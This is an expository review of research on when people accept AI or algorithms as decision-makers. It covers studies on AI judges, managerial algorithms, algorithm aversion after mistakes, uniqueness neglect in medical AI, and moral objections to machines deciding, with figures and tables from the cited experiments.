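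The cases at the top of this order mostly involve people who know each other or someone who has hurt another person directly. Those at the bottom could often be settled by checking the facts against a rule, such as whether a driver ran a red light. Seriousness does not explain the order. Participants wanted a human more for a drunken commotion in a park than for large-scale drug trafficking or a fatal building collapse, and slightly more for a divorce than for a murder.

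Still, people who wanted a human for one group nearly always wanted one for the other (correlation 0.81), so the difference between the groups is small compared with people's general preference for or against AI. Participants also had to fill in the details of each one-sentence description themselves, so a high rating for divorce may reflect the kind of divorce they imagined.

Divorce ranked highest of all 46 disputes, which may help explain the results from Yalcin and colleagues, although their participants were American. People may already strongly associate even a simple divorce case with human judgment. Complexity might have had a larger effect on people's willingness to go before an AI judge if the case had been a traffic dispute or a contract claim.

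Fujita and Watamura followed this with an experiment on 596 people that varied how emotional and how typical a dispute was. They expected people to accept AI more readily in common disputes with many precedents, and less readily in emotional ones. Both features affected the answers, but the effects depended partly on participants' gender, general trust and attitudes to AI. The strongest predictor was what people expected of AI, which accounted for about 25% of the variation in acceptance. Whether people think a case is too complicated for AI therefore depends heavily on what they think AI can do, as well as on the case.

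A lack of feeling can also count in AI's favour. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025) contrasts the idea that a fair judge applies the same rules to everyone without personal favour with the idea that a fair judge understands people's motives and circumstances. The two ideas conflict when, for example, someone gets a parking ticket for being three minutes late after helping a friend look for her keys.

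In a survey experiment with 793 Swiss university students, both consistent rule-following and empathy affected whether participants considered it permissible for AI to decide criminal cases. People who object to AI in an emotional case may therefore still value its consistency. Empathy mattered more to students with a stronger need for social contact and solidarity.

There is similar evidence about cases that raise questions of fairness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges but were slightly more approving of AI in such cases. Racial and ethnic minorities were more approving of AI judges than the majority population. This would fit a suggestion by Yalcin and colleagues that AI judges may do better where people trust the courts less, although they were writing about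 differences between countries.

In a set of experiments on murder trials, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) found no preference for humans over AI. Participants chose a sentence after seeing a judgment from either a human judge or an AI. They chose suspended sentences more often when there were mitigating circumstances, but the source of the judgment made no difference. Murder is both serious and emotional, so this result seems to contradict the others. However, participants made the sentencing decision themselves and used the AI only for advice, and people may accept an AI's opinion on a case that they would not want it to decide.

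### Simple and complex decisions at work

The difference between advising and deciding also appears in management. In two survey experiments for *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, Nagtegaal (2021) asked 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees about procedural fairness, or how fair they considered the process behind a decision, apart from its outcome. The decision came from a manager, an algorithm or a manager using an algorithm.

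Université Laval's research summary *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale* gives setting an employee's daily expense allowance as an example of a low-complexity decision, and evaluating an employee's performance as an example of a high-complexity one.

In Nagtegaal's study, employees thought the process for low-complexity decisions was fairer when an algorithm decided. According to Université Laval, they saw managers as subjective and biased, and algorithms as objective. Lee had found the opposite for hiring and evaluation, although managers can be biased in those tasks too. The employees in Nagtegaal's study seem to have objected to a manager's discretion mainly when the decision did not appear to need it.

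For high-complexity decisions, employees considered it fairer to involve a manager than to let an algorithm decide alone. Yet Nagtegaal also found that adding an algorithm to the manager's decision-making could increase procedural fairness. If employees had thought an algorithm was useless for a performance review, adding one should not have helped, so their objection was to leaving the manager out.

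The experiments cannot show which part of complexity mattered because, as Université Laval points out, they treat complexity as it occurs in practice, without separating technical complexity from questions of values. A performance review is harder to reduce to numbers than an expense allowance, but it is also more personal and can do more damage to a career. Because these are different tasks, the comparison is more like Lee's than like the one between three versions of the same divorce. The participants all worked in office or customer service jobs, so teachers, nurses or police officers might see things differently.

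### How serious a mistake would be

Studies of stakes have a similar problem, because serious decisions usually differ from trivial ones in other ways too. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) partly addressed this in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* by telling participants exactly how well the algorithm and the human would perform.

In November 2020, 143 students at a German university each imagined running a business that offered one of six services. They chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. For every service, the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Students then drew a card to determine whether the service succeeded. They received €2 for taking part and another €4 if it succeeded, so choosing the human experts cost them €0.40 on average.

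| Service | Seriousness of the decision (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

People chose the algorithm less often for services where failure would do the most harm outside the laboratory. Across the three services that Filiz and colleagues classed as serious (scans, driving and criminal files), 51% chose it, compared with 71% across the other three. For each extra point of seriousness that a student perceived, the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by about four percentage points. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that people would think harder about an important decision, notice the algorithm's better odds and choose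 it.

The figures for individual services are rough because each had only 22 to 25 students. Scans, driving and criminal files also differ from recipes and weather in ways other than their stakes. The researchers found no sign that everyday familiarity with a task explained the results, but they could not rule out every other difference. A failed service cost a student the same €4 in each case, so the experiment measured reactions to imagined consequences.

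In this study, three-quarters of the students who read about matchmaking chose the algorithm, whereas Castelo and colleagues had found that few people clicked on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice. Unlike the advertisement, the study gave people a success rate and a financial reason to use the algorithm. Doubts about AI in a subjective task may therefore matter less when people have clear evidence of its performance and little to lose.

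Other studies conflict on whether higher stakes make people less willing to use AI. Michel and Siegrist's Swiss participants wanted less AI in tasks they considered riskier, and Castelo and colleagues found less reliance on algorithms where mistakes were serious. But in an experiment by Renier and colleagues, cited by Filiz and colleagues, how badly an algorithm's mistake affected someone, for example by wrongly denying them a job or a loan, had no effect on algorithm aversion. The algorithm had already failed, so people may have been reacting to the mistake itself. On balance, higher stakes probably make people less willing to delegate to AI, but no experiment covered here tests whether changing only the stakes of a decision changes who people think should make it.

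### When difficulty makes AI more attractive

A hard problem can give people a reason to seek AI's help. Marketing researchers have proposed that people who consider AI more intelligent than humans are more likely to follow its advice, but only when a task seems complex. On this view, people facing a simple choice have little reason to look beyond their own judgment. The idea fits the divorce experiments, in which a mortgage and an inheritance did not reduce trust in the AI judge. It also fits the finding that public employees saw it as fair to give managers an algorithm for complex decisions.

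People can trust AI too much in ambiguous cases. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments that simulated life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous information. After participants made an initial choice, a robot, either physically present or on a screen, gave its opinion. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and its recommendations were random. Participants often changed their minds when it disagreed with them, even though a wrong decision would have meant the simulated deaths of innocent people.

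These participants kept the final say, whereas the German students had to hand over the whole task. High stakes may therefore make people reluctant to delegate to AI but not cautious about its advice. Someone who insists that a human must decide a difficult case could still follow the AI's advice, especially if they are unsure of their own answer.

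## Why people expect AI to fail in unusual cases

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess mortgage applications, and one applicant's income fell last year because she was caring for her father. A friend of hers might expect the system to reject her application because its rules include an income limit and no exception for carers. The friend might also think that the system has made this mistake before without learning from it, or that it will treat her as a typical applicant with a low income. The friend feels sure that a loan officer would understand her situation.

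Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested each of these expectations about what AI can do. (Some people also consider AI inappropriate for certain tasks however well it performs, according to the HBS AI Institute.) Experiments give good evidence that people doubt whether algorithms can learn from mistakes or take account of the individual. But most of these experiments were about older kinds of software, and it is less clear whether people think the same of language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

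### Fixed rules

*Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on why people resist AI and sorts the reasons into five groups: people see AI as hard to understand, unfeeling, rigid, too independent and not human. Nick Haslam, one of the researchers, expands on rigidity in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023), writing that people often see AI as inflexible, incapable of learning and unable to adapt to each person's characteristics.

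Haslam suggests that people probably expect AI to fail in unusual cases because earlier tools did not adapt. This is plausible, since anyone whose problem did not fit any option on a telephone menu has used a machine that could not handle an exception. However, the researchers did not test this explanation.

Clegg, Hofstetter and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Mind of the Machine*, compared two kinds of machine, whereas most research in this area compares a machine with a person. They asked consumers about products such as robot vacuum cleaners and smart refrigerators, some with algorithms that can learn and adapt and others with algorithms that programmers had fixed entirely in advance. Across six studies, people generally preferred the adaptive products.

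The preference depended on how many different solutions people wanted from the product. A robot vacuum cleaner in a playroom has to get around different toys every evening, while one in an empty corridor can take the same path each time. In an earlier version of the research, Hofstetter, Clegg and colleagues (2021) found that people saw pre-programmed algorithms as less creative but more predictable. Calling a product pre-programmed usually made people less willing to adopt it, but the predictability could also make them more willing.

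People do not always see fixed rules as a fault. They seem to recognise something like the economists' distinction between routine and non-routine tasks, and to want a machine that suits the task. They also do not assume that every algorithm is rigid, since they respond differently when they learn that one can adapt. But these studies concerned household products, where mistakes usually do little harm. They cannot show whether people would also find an adaptive algorithm more acceptable for deciding a mortgage application or a prison sentence.

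### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People can start to distrust an algorithm, however, once they see it make a mistake.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done, using details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

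The researchers varied what people saw before they chose between the model and themselves. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each one. Another group made 15 predictions and learned how accurate they were. A third group saw both sets of predictions, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

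Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. Yet people who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even though most of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. The pattern was similar when people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, where their own errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

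People were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's predictions. People's confidence in their own predictions fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 after they saw their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

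Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected far too much of it. In the largest study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. However, they also expected to get about 17 right themselves, while people got only two on average.

In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with a human forecaster on particular abilities. The forecaster was the participant in three studies and someone else in the fourth. Ratings ranged from 1 (the model was much better) to 5 (the human was much better), with 3 meaning they were equal. The table gives the averages from two studies for each task.

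| Ability | Predicting students' success | Predicting states' ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from mistakes | 3.91 and 3.81 | 3.74 and 3.67 |
| Getting better with practice | 3.85 and 3.77 | 3.66 and 3.63 |
| Detecting exceptions | 3.55 and 3.91 | 3.02 and 2.98 |
| Treating each case individually | 3.60 and 3.48 | 2.94 and 2.89 |
| Avoiding obvious mistakes | 2.68 and 2.55 | 2.64 and 2.62 |
| Weighing information consistently | 2.33 and 2.05 | 2.49 and 2.29 |

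Dietvorst and colleagues included exploratory questions about how people compared humans with the model. People thought humans were better at learning in both tasks, but better at detecting exceptions only when the cases were students. For states, they rated the human and the model about equal at detecting exceptions. This suggests that people expect algorithms to miss exceptional people, but not every kind of exception. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tasks also had different kinds of participants and the model was much more accurate for states.

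Later experiments suggest that people do not always judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants who learned that an AI and a human forecaster had previously made equally large errors did not abandon the AI. The researchers conclude that people were quite rationally revising their view of which forecaster was more competent.

The difference may lie in how people learned about the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues had people watch individual predictions miss, while people in the later experiments read the size of the error. Watching a model badly misjudge a particular student may reduce trust more than reading a figure that includes the same mistake.

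### Doubts that algorithms can learn

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, propose that mistakes count more heavily against algorithms because people expect a person to learn from a mistake, but may take an algorithm's mistake as a sign that it is broken and will repeat it. Someone with unusual circumstances who reasons this way would expect the system to get cases like theirs wrong every time.

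Reich and colleagues tested the idea in seven studies of people recruited online. In the first, 200 people rated how well a human and an algorithm could learn and improve while doing a task, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave humans 5.78 and algorithms 4.60 for recommending a treatment for a disease, and 5.54 and 4.69 for predicting someone's personality traits. The researchers chose treatment as an objective task and personality as a subjective one, so doubts about learning are not limited to subjective tasks.

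Another 200 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm whose personality assessments had been correct 80% of the time. People trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 compared with 4.62) and thought the psychologist was much better able to learn from mistakes (5.77 compared with 4.48).

The researchers then showed some people a record in which the algorithm or psychologist had been correct 60% of the time in the first three months, 70% in the first six months and 80% in the first year. Seeing this improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, which was about the level of trust in the psychologist. It did not change trust in the psychologist, presumably because people already assumed that a psychologist would improve.

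In the next study, 300 people chose whether to rely on a psychologist or an algorithm to assess another participant's personality. They believed they could win $1 by choosing the more accurate one.

| What people knew about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| It was correct 80% of the time | 51% |
| It had improved from 60% to 80% | 66% |

Evidence of improvement helped, but having any record made a larger difference. No version included the psychologist's record, so the study cannot show what people would have chosen if they had seen both records.

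People may have chosen the algorithm because it had become more accurate, rather than because it could learn. If it was correct 70% of the time in its first six months and 80% over the whole year, it must have been correct about 90% of the time in the second half.

Two other results make this explanation less likely. The same figures did not raise trust in the psychologist. In a final study of 800 people, Reich and colleagues described an algorithm that selected art for an online gallery, and gave separate figures for each year. The share of its selections that sold rose from 55% to 60% and then 65%, so it ended no more accurate than an algorithm with a steady 65%. On a scale from 0 (prefer a human curator) to 100 (prefer the algorithm), ratings averaged 48 for the improving algorithm and 41 for the steady one. Learning therefore seems to matter, though the effect was modest and people still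 leaned slightly towards the curator.

People's doubts about whether AI can learn can change with very little information. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people to choose between judging the quality of an artwork themselves and leaving it to a machine. When the machine was called an "algorithm", 44% chose it, compared with 67% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". The researchers gave no evidence that the second worked better, but its name implied that it could learn.

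### Missing the individual

Even an algorithm that learns constantly could treat everyone as an average case. Uniqueness neglect is the worry that AI will do this and miss what is particular to a person. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed it as a reason patients resist medical AI in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, and they were willing to pay less for it.

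Several results connect this reluctance to uniqueness neglect. The reluctance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when people were considering care for someone else.

The last result is surprising if people think that AI cannot deal with individuals at all, because other patients are individuals too. People may instead think that standard treatment is good enough for most patients, but not for themselves. They are also concerned for others they know to be unusual. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports that in the same research, people hesitated to recommend a computer to a patient with a unique medical condition.

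Uniqueness neglect also helps explain why people want human oversight. Resistance to medical AI disappeared when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it. NYU Stern describes this arrangement as an automated provider with additional input from a physician. Patients may expect the physician to notice if the AI's advice does not suit them.

People who worry about uniqueness neglect may still accept medical AI. A commentary on the experiments pointed out that people preferred the human provider when the human and the AI had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when it had the better one. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had claimed only that people resist AI when everything else is equal. On this account, patients' worry about AI is one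 consideration among others, and a sufficiently better record can outweigh it.

### Missing the context

Employees have a similar worry about decisions at work. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argue that people expect an algorithm to turn a person's qualities into numbers, so that it cannot consider those qualities in light of the person's circumstances. For example, a salesperson's poor results might look different to someone who knew she had spent the year training three new colleagues.

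In their first experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half of its workforce. Either managers or an algorithm chose the workers by considering "a variety of factors". On a seven-point scale, people rated the managers' decision 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21.

On average, people guessed that the algorithm considered 7.5 factors and the managers 6.0, so they did not think it considered too little information. They thought it gave about as much consideration as the managers to measurable factors such as hours worked, but less to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 compared with 5.43). This difference partly explained why they found the algorithm less fair. It also matches the doubts that Lee's participants had about hiring algorithms.

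Newman and colleagues then tested the idea with 1,654 employees of a large private university, who knew that changes to personnel policy were coming. The employees read about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a human resources team or an algorithm would make the decisions. The process would emphasise either measurable factors, such as project completion rates, or personal qualities, such as leadership skills.

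| Average fairness rating (1–7) | |
|---|---|
| Human resources team | 3.52 |
| Algorithm | 3.35 |
| Emphasis on personal qualities | 3.58 |
| Emphasis on measurable factors | 3.30 |

The gap between the team and the algorithm was much smaller than in the first experiment. The factors the process considered mattered somewhat more than whether a team or an algorithm carried it out. Employees who dislike being judged only on their completion rate may dislike it almost as much when a person does it.

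Employees who read that the algorithm would consider leadership and attitude found it fairer, but its fairness ratings remained below the team's. Newman and colleagues had suggested beforehand that such a result could mean people assume an algorithm ignores context, whatever they read about it. It could equally reflect a general dislike of algorithms unrelated to context. Only about 16% of the employees contacted took part, so those with strong feelings about personnel decisions may be overrepresented.

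### How people expect a computer to use evidence

English and colleagues tested more directly whether people expect a machine to overlook evidence about a particular case. In six experiments with 2,664 Americans, they compared evidence about the case itself (individuating information) with evidence about how common something is in general (base rates).

English and colleagues asked people to predict how a judge, either a human or an "autonomous computer system", would decide a case in which a bus had run over a woman's dog and the Blue Bus Company was on trial. The evidence was either that the company owned 85% of the buses in the area, which is a base rate, or that a witness who could identify bus colours correctly 85% of the time had seen a blue bus. Earlier research had found that people considered the company equally likely to be responsible in both situations, but were much more willing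 to find it guilty on the word of a witness.

The researchers expected people to think that a computer judge would treat the two kinds of evidence alike, since the figure was 85% for both. The first four experiments did not support this. People thought both judges would be more likely to convict on a witness's evidence than on the other kind, and this difference was not detectably smaller for the computer.

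The fifth experiment did support the idea. It described a taxi that had either injured a woman or rushed an injured woman to hospital. People rated a human judge as more likely to act on a witness's word than on a base rate, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of the computer did not differ significantly between the two kinds of evidence.

One difference between the experiments was that the first four included cartoons of the judges, so the sixth, with 935 people, showed the cartoons to only some participants. The table shows how much more likely people thought each judge was to punish the taxi company based on a witness than based on a base rate.

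| Judge | With cartoons | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Computer | 0.47 | 0.05 |

English and colleagues suspect that the cartoons made the scenario seem like fiction, in which a computer might well think like a person. Whatever the reason, the cartoons removed most of the belief that a computer cannot tell evidence about an individual from a general statistic, so that belief appears fragile.

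In all six experiments, people also expected the computer to act more readily than the human on either kind of evidence. In the second experiment, for example, they rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.30 out of 7 for the computer and 4.61 for the human. So they expected the computer to convict on the witness's word when a human judge might hesitate.

English and colleagues suggest that people may think computers cannot feel uncertain, which would give them another reason to expect AI to fail in unusual cases. A judge who finds a case strange can hold back because the evidence seems too weak, whereas a computer might decide anyway. The researchers did not measure this belief, so it is only a possible explanation.

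### Overrating how well people understand human decisions

People who expect AI to fail where a human would succeed must also have some idea of what the human would do. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found in *The Human Black-Box* that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm makes a decision, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). Some gave the rating immediately, while others first had to explain in detail how the human or algorithm decides, which tends to reveal gaps in a person's knowledge.

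| Decision | Human: rated straight away | Human: rated after explaining | Algorithm: rated straight away | Algorithm: rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video job interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had to explain the decision rated their understanding of the judge, recruiter and radiologist much lower than people who did not. Ratings for the algorithms fell less because they started lower. After explaining, people claimed only slightly more understanding of a judge or radiologist than of an algorithm, but still noticeably more understanding of a recruiter, perhaps because many had been through job interviews.

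Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does something similar. To test this with another 400 people, they told some that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. Those who read that it was easy overestimated their understanding of a judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those who read that it was difficult. The information did not significantly change how much people overestimated their understanding of an algorithm.

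In another experiment, people first described how they differed from a radiologist. This reduced how much they overestimated their understanding of radiologists, from 1.06 points to 0.36.

The same thing may happen when someone imagines an unusual case. The mortgage applicant's friend would make an exception for a carer, so they assume a loan officer would too, although the officer may have to apply the same income limit as the AI system. This is an inference from Bonezzi and colleagues' results, as they did not study unusual cases. In an additional experiment on recruitment, they found that this false sense of understanding led people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones.

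In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) report five experiments with 2,699 people. They found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide.

### Whether the beliefs carry over to language models

Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT. Participants answered questions about a "statistical model", an "algorithm" or an "autonomous computer system", usually based on a short description. A chatbot user can explain in ordinary words that their income fell because they were caring for a parent, and the reply will usually take this into account. That experience could weaken the belief that AI follows fixed rules and overlooks personal circumstances.

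Research from 2025 and 2026 does not yet establish whether people now assume that algorithms learn. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five studies in which 1,167 people could use algorithms or their advice in a financial or healthcare task, with money at stake. People made more use of algorithms labeled "learning". The label should have made little difference if they already assumed that any modern algorithm learns. But the studies tested predictive algorithms, and people may think differently about chatbots.

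People still believe that AI is unfeeling, even after the arrival of chatbots. For *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), researchers asked 100 people to rate how a typical AI or a typical person makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (mainly by feeling) to 9 (mainly by reason). The average was 8.35 for AI and 4.33 for a person. A second study, with 101 people, let participants say that a decision-maker uses both reason and feeling, and the difference between AI and people was still very large.

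The belief also affected how people behaved. In a third study, participants played a game in which two players must agree on how to divide money. People often turn down unequal offers in this game even though accepting would leave them better off. Participants who thought they were playing against an AI acted more in line with their financial interest than those who thought their opponent was human.

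However, people who see AI as driven by reason do not necessarily see it as rigid. Someone could believe that a language model has no feelings and still expect it to reason sensibly about an unusual case. The researchers also asked about a "typical" AI to keep people from thinking of particular kinds, so their results do not separate opinions of chatbots from opinions of other AI.

Uniqueness neglect seems the most likely of these beliefs to persist as AI improves, because people can hold it without thinking that AI is crude or lacks information. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. Jackson Lu, one of its researchers, says people feel that AI cannot grasp their personal situation even if it has learned from a wealth of data. They want a human recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from other people.

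Doubts about whether AI can learn are harder to assess because "learning" can mean several things. A chatbot can correct itself when a user points out a mistake, but the correction usually does not change the underlying model, which may make the same mistake with the next user. People who say that chatbots do not learn from their mistakes may therefore be fairly accurate, and those who disagree may be thinking of a single conversation. Surveys would have to ask separately about learning within a conversation and lasting changes to the model.

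A direct test would give everyone the same unusual case, but tell some people that an algorithm will decide it and others that a chatbot will. Ideally, some participants would first use the chatbot to discuss a problem of their own. None of the studies described here ran such a test. Earlier results give reasons to expect either outcome. The words "machine learning" alone made people more willing to use an algorithm, but university employees still found an algorithm slightly less fair than a human team after reading that the algorithm would consider their personal qualities.

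## Whether people object to AI's ability or to AI deciding at all

Two people may both refuse to let AI decide whether a prisoner gets parole, one because they think the AI would misjudge the prisoner, and the other because they think a person ought to make a decision like that even if an AI would make it better. Both would be counted as opponents in a survey. But proof that the AI predicts reoffending more accurately than a parole board should persuade someone who doubts its ability, and make little difference to someone who objects to AI deciding at all.

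To separate objections to AI's ability from objections to AI deciding at all, researchers tell people that an AI performs well and see who still refuses to hand over a task. They find both kinds of objection. Many people become more willing, but some still refuse, especially when the work involves care, faith or judging others.

### Jobs that people would give to better, cheaper AI

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, surveyed 2,357 American adults whose demographics matched the census. Each participant rated ten occupations, chosen at random from 940, after reading a standard description of each job. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a university seminar on the survey, describes the questions. Participants first said whether AI with its current capabilities should assist workers with their core tasks or take those tasks over completely. They then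 answered again for an imagined AI that outperformed people in the job at a much lower cost.

| | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Most people support automation with current AI | 30% |
| Most people support automation if AI is better and much cheaper | 58% |
| Off-limits in either case | 12% |

These percentages count occupations, not people. Current AI lacked majority support in 70% of occupations, and better, cheaper AI gained it in only two-fifths of those. In about 30% of all occupations, most people did not support automation even by superior AI, yet did not clearly find it morally repugnant. These figures support a weaker claim than Friis and Riley's conclusion that, for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about performance and will fade as AI improves.

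Support may have risen in those occupations without reaching half. Some participants may also have been thinking of unemployment, which better and cheaper AI would make more likely. Others may not have believed that AI could ever do the job well, even though the survey asked them to imagine that it could.

To identify the off-limits occupations, Friis and Riley asked people how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate if its average was above the midpoint of 4 by more than chance could explain. Clergy scored highest (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest (2.17).

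Athletes are the clearest case of an objection unrelated to AI's ability. A machine can already travel faster than any sprinter, but people watch a race to see what other people can do. At the other end, biostatisticians scored only 2.54, although their work requires a good deal of judgment. So people do not object to AI doing a job simply because the work is non-routine.

The 12% figure depends partly on the size of the survey. Each occupation had only about 25 ratings, so many averages were too uncertain to classify. With more ratings, some occupations that Friis and Riley call morally ambivalent would have moved into the repugnant group and others into the permissible group.

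Occupations also combine tasks that people may see differently. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists fraud examiners among the jobs that AI can do but people do not want it to do. Yet MIT cites fraud detection as a task for which people tend to favour AI. Both could be true, since a fraud examiner may also have to question and accuse people. By contrast, people would accept the automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' jobs before AI can deliver it.

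Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions within jobs when they asked academics and communications professionals how they used generative AI. Some of the reasons people gave were about AI's ability, such as its inaccuracy or ignorance of local context, while others were about what people should do themselves. One academic would let AI pick out key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution", an objection that would still apply if AI wrote better lectures.

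Friis and Riley's participants were far more willing to let AI help a worker than replace one. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94–96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work. Like the survey's other headline figures, this may be a share of occupations rather than respondents. If so, most people accepted AI assistance in at least half of the occupations they considered off-limits for automation.

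### Moral decisions when the machine does well

Friis and Riley asked about whole jobs and an imaginary AI, whereas Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), asked about particular decisions with lives or freedom at stake. In nine studies, online participants from the United States and Canada read about a machine or a person making such a decision. In most studies, they rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that decision-maker to be in charge. The table shows average ratings from five of the studies.

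| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Firing a missile at a terrorist, which kills four children instead | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Operating on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operating on an injured child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human even when the operation succeeded. In another version of the missile story, the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. This good outcome raised ratings of both the officer and the computer, but did not detectably narrow the gap between them.

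However, one good outcome is weak evidence of ability. The operation had only a 5% chance of killing the child, so the child would probably have survived even if a poor decision-maker had chosen the operation. People who doubted the machine's judgment therefore had little reason to change their minds.

A later study gave better evidence because it told people the success rates. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer called HealthComp should decide on the operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer.

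Neither explanation accounts for both figures by itself. If people cared only about performance, they should have split roughly evenly when the records were equal, and nearly all of them should have chosen the computer when its record was better. If they refused to let a computer decide, its better record should not have mattered. Most people seem to have wanted a human unless the computer was clearly better, and 28% wanted a human even then.

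The result changed when people could not compare the doctor and the computer directly. In a separate experiment, each person read about only one of them, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. People did not find the computer significantly more acceptable at 95% than at 75%. Bigman and Gray remark that people would almost rather have an average doctor (2.94) than an expert machine (2.63), though that difference could be due to chance.

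They take this as a sign of how hard the aversion is to overcome. But a higher success rate did not make the doctor more acceptable either. People may have found a success rate hard to judge without another to compare it with, or thought that any doctor is entitled to make medical decisions. The experiment therefore cannot show that people ignore performance only when a machine is deciding.

Much of the resistance disappeared when the doctor kept the final decision. Given three options, 64 of 100 people wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 4 wanted the computer alone. Most of these people objected to the computer having the final say, not to its involvement.

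### Whether a decision-maker needs a mind

Bigman and Gray think people resist machines partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. They distinguish the capacity to think and plan from the capacity to feel. On a five-point scale, people rated the parole computer 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. Statistically, these ratings accounted for part of the difference in how permissible people found it for the computer and the committee to decide.

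People apply a similar standard to other people. When Bigman and Gray described a military officer as low in either capacity, participants found it less acceptable for him to decide on a missile strike. In one study, HealthComp spoke in an expressive voice and said it could experience emotions, but this raised its average rating for feeling only from 1.14 to 1.95 and did not significantly raise ratings of how permissible it was for HealthComp to decide. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may also be unnerving, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

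A belief that AI has no feelings can support either objection. Someone may think that a judge without compassion will miss what matters in a case, which is a doubt about ability. Others may think that only a being who can feel remorse or sympathy has the right to send people to prison.

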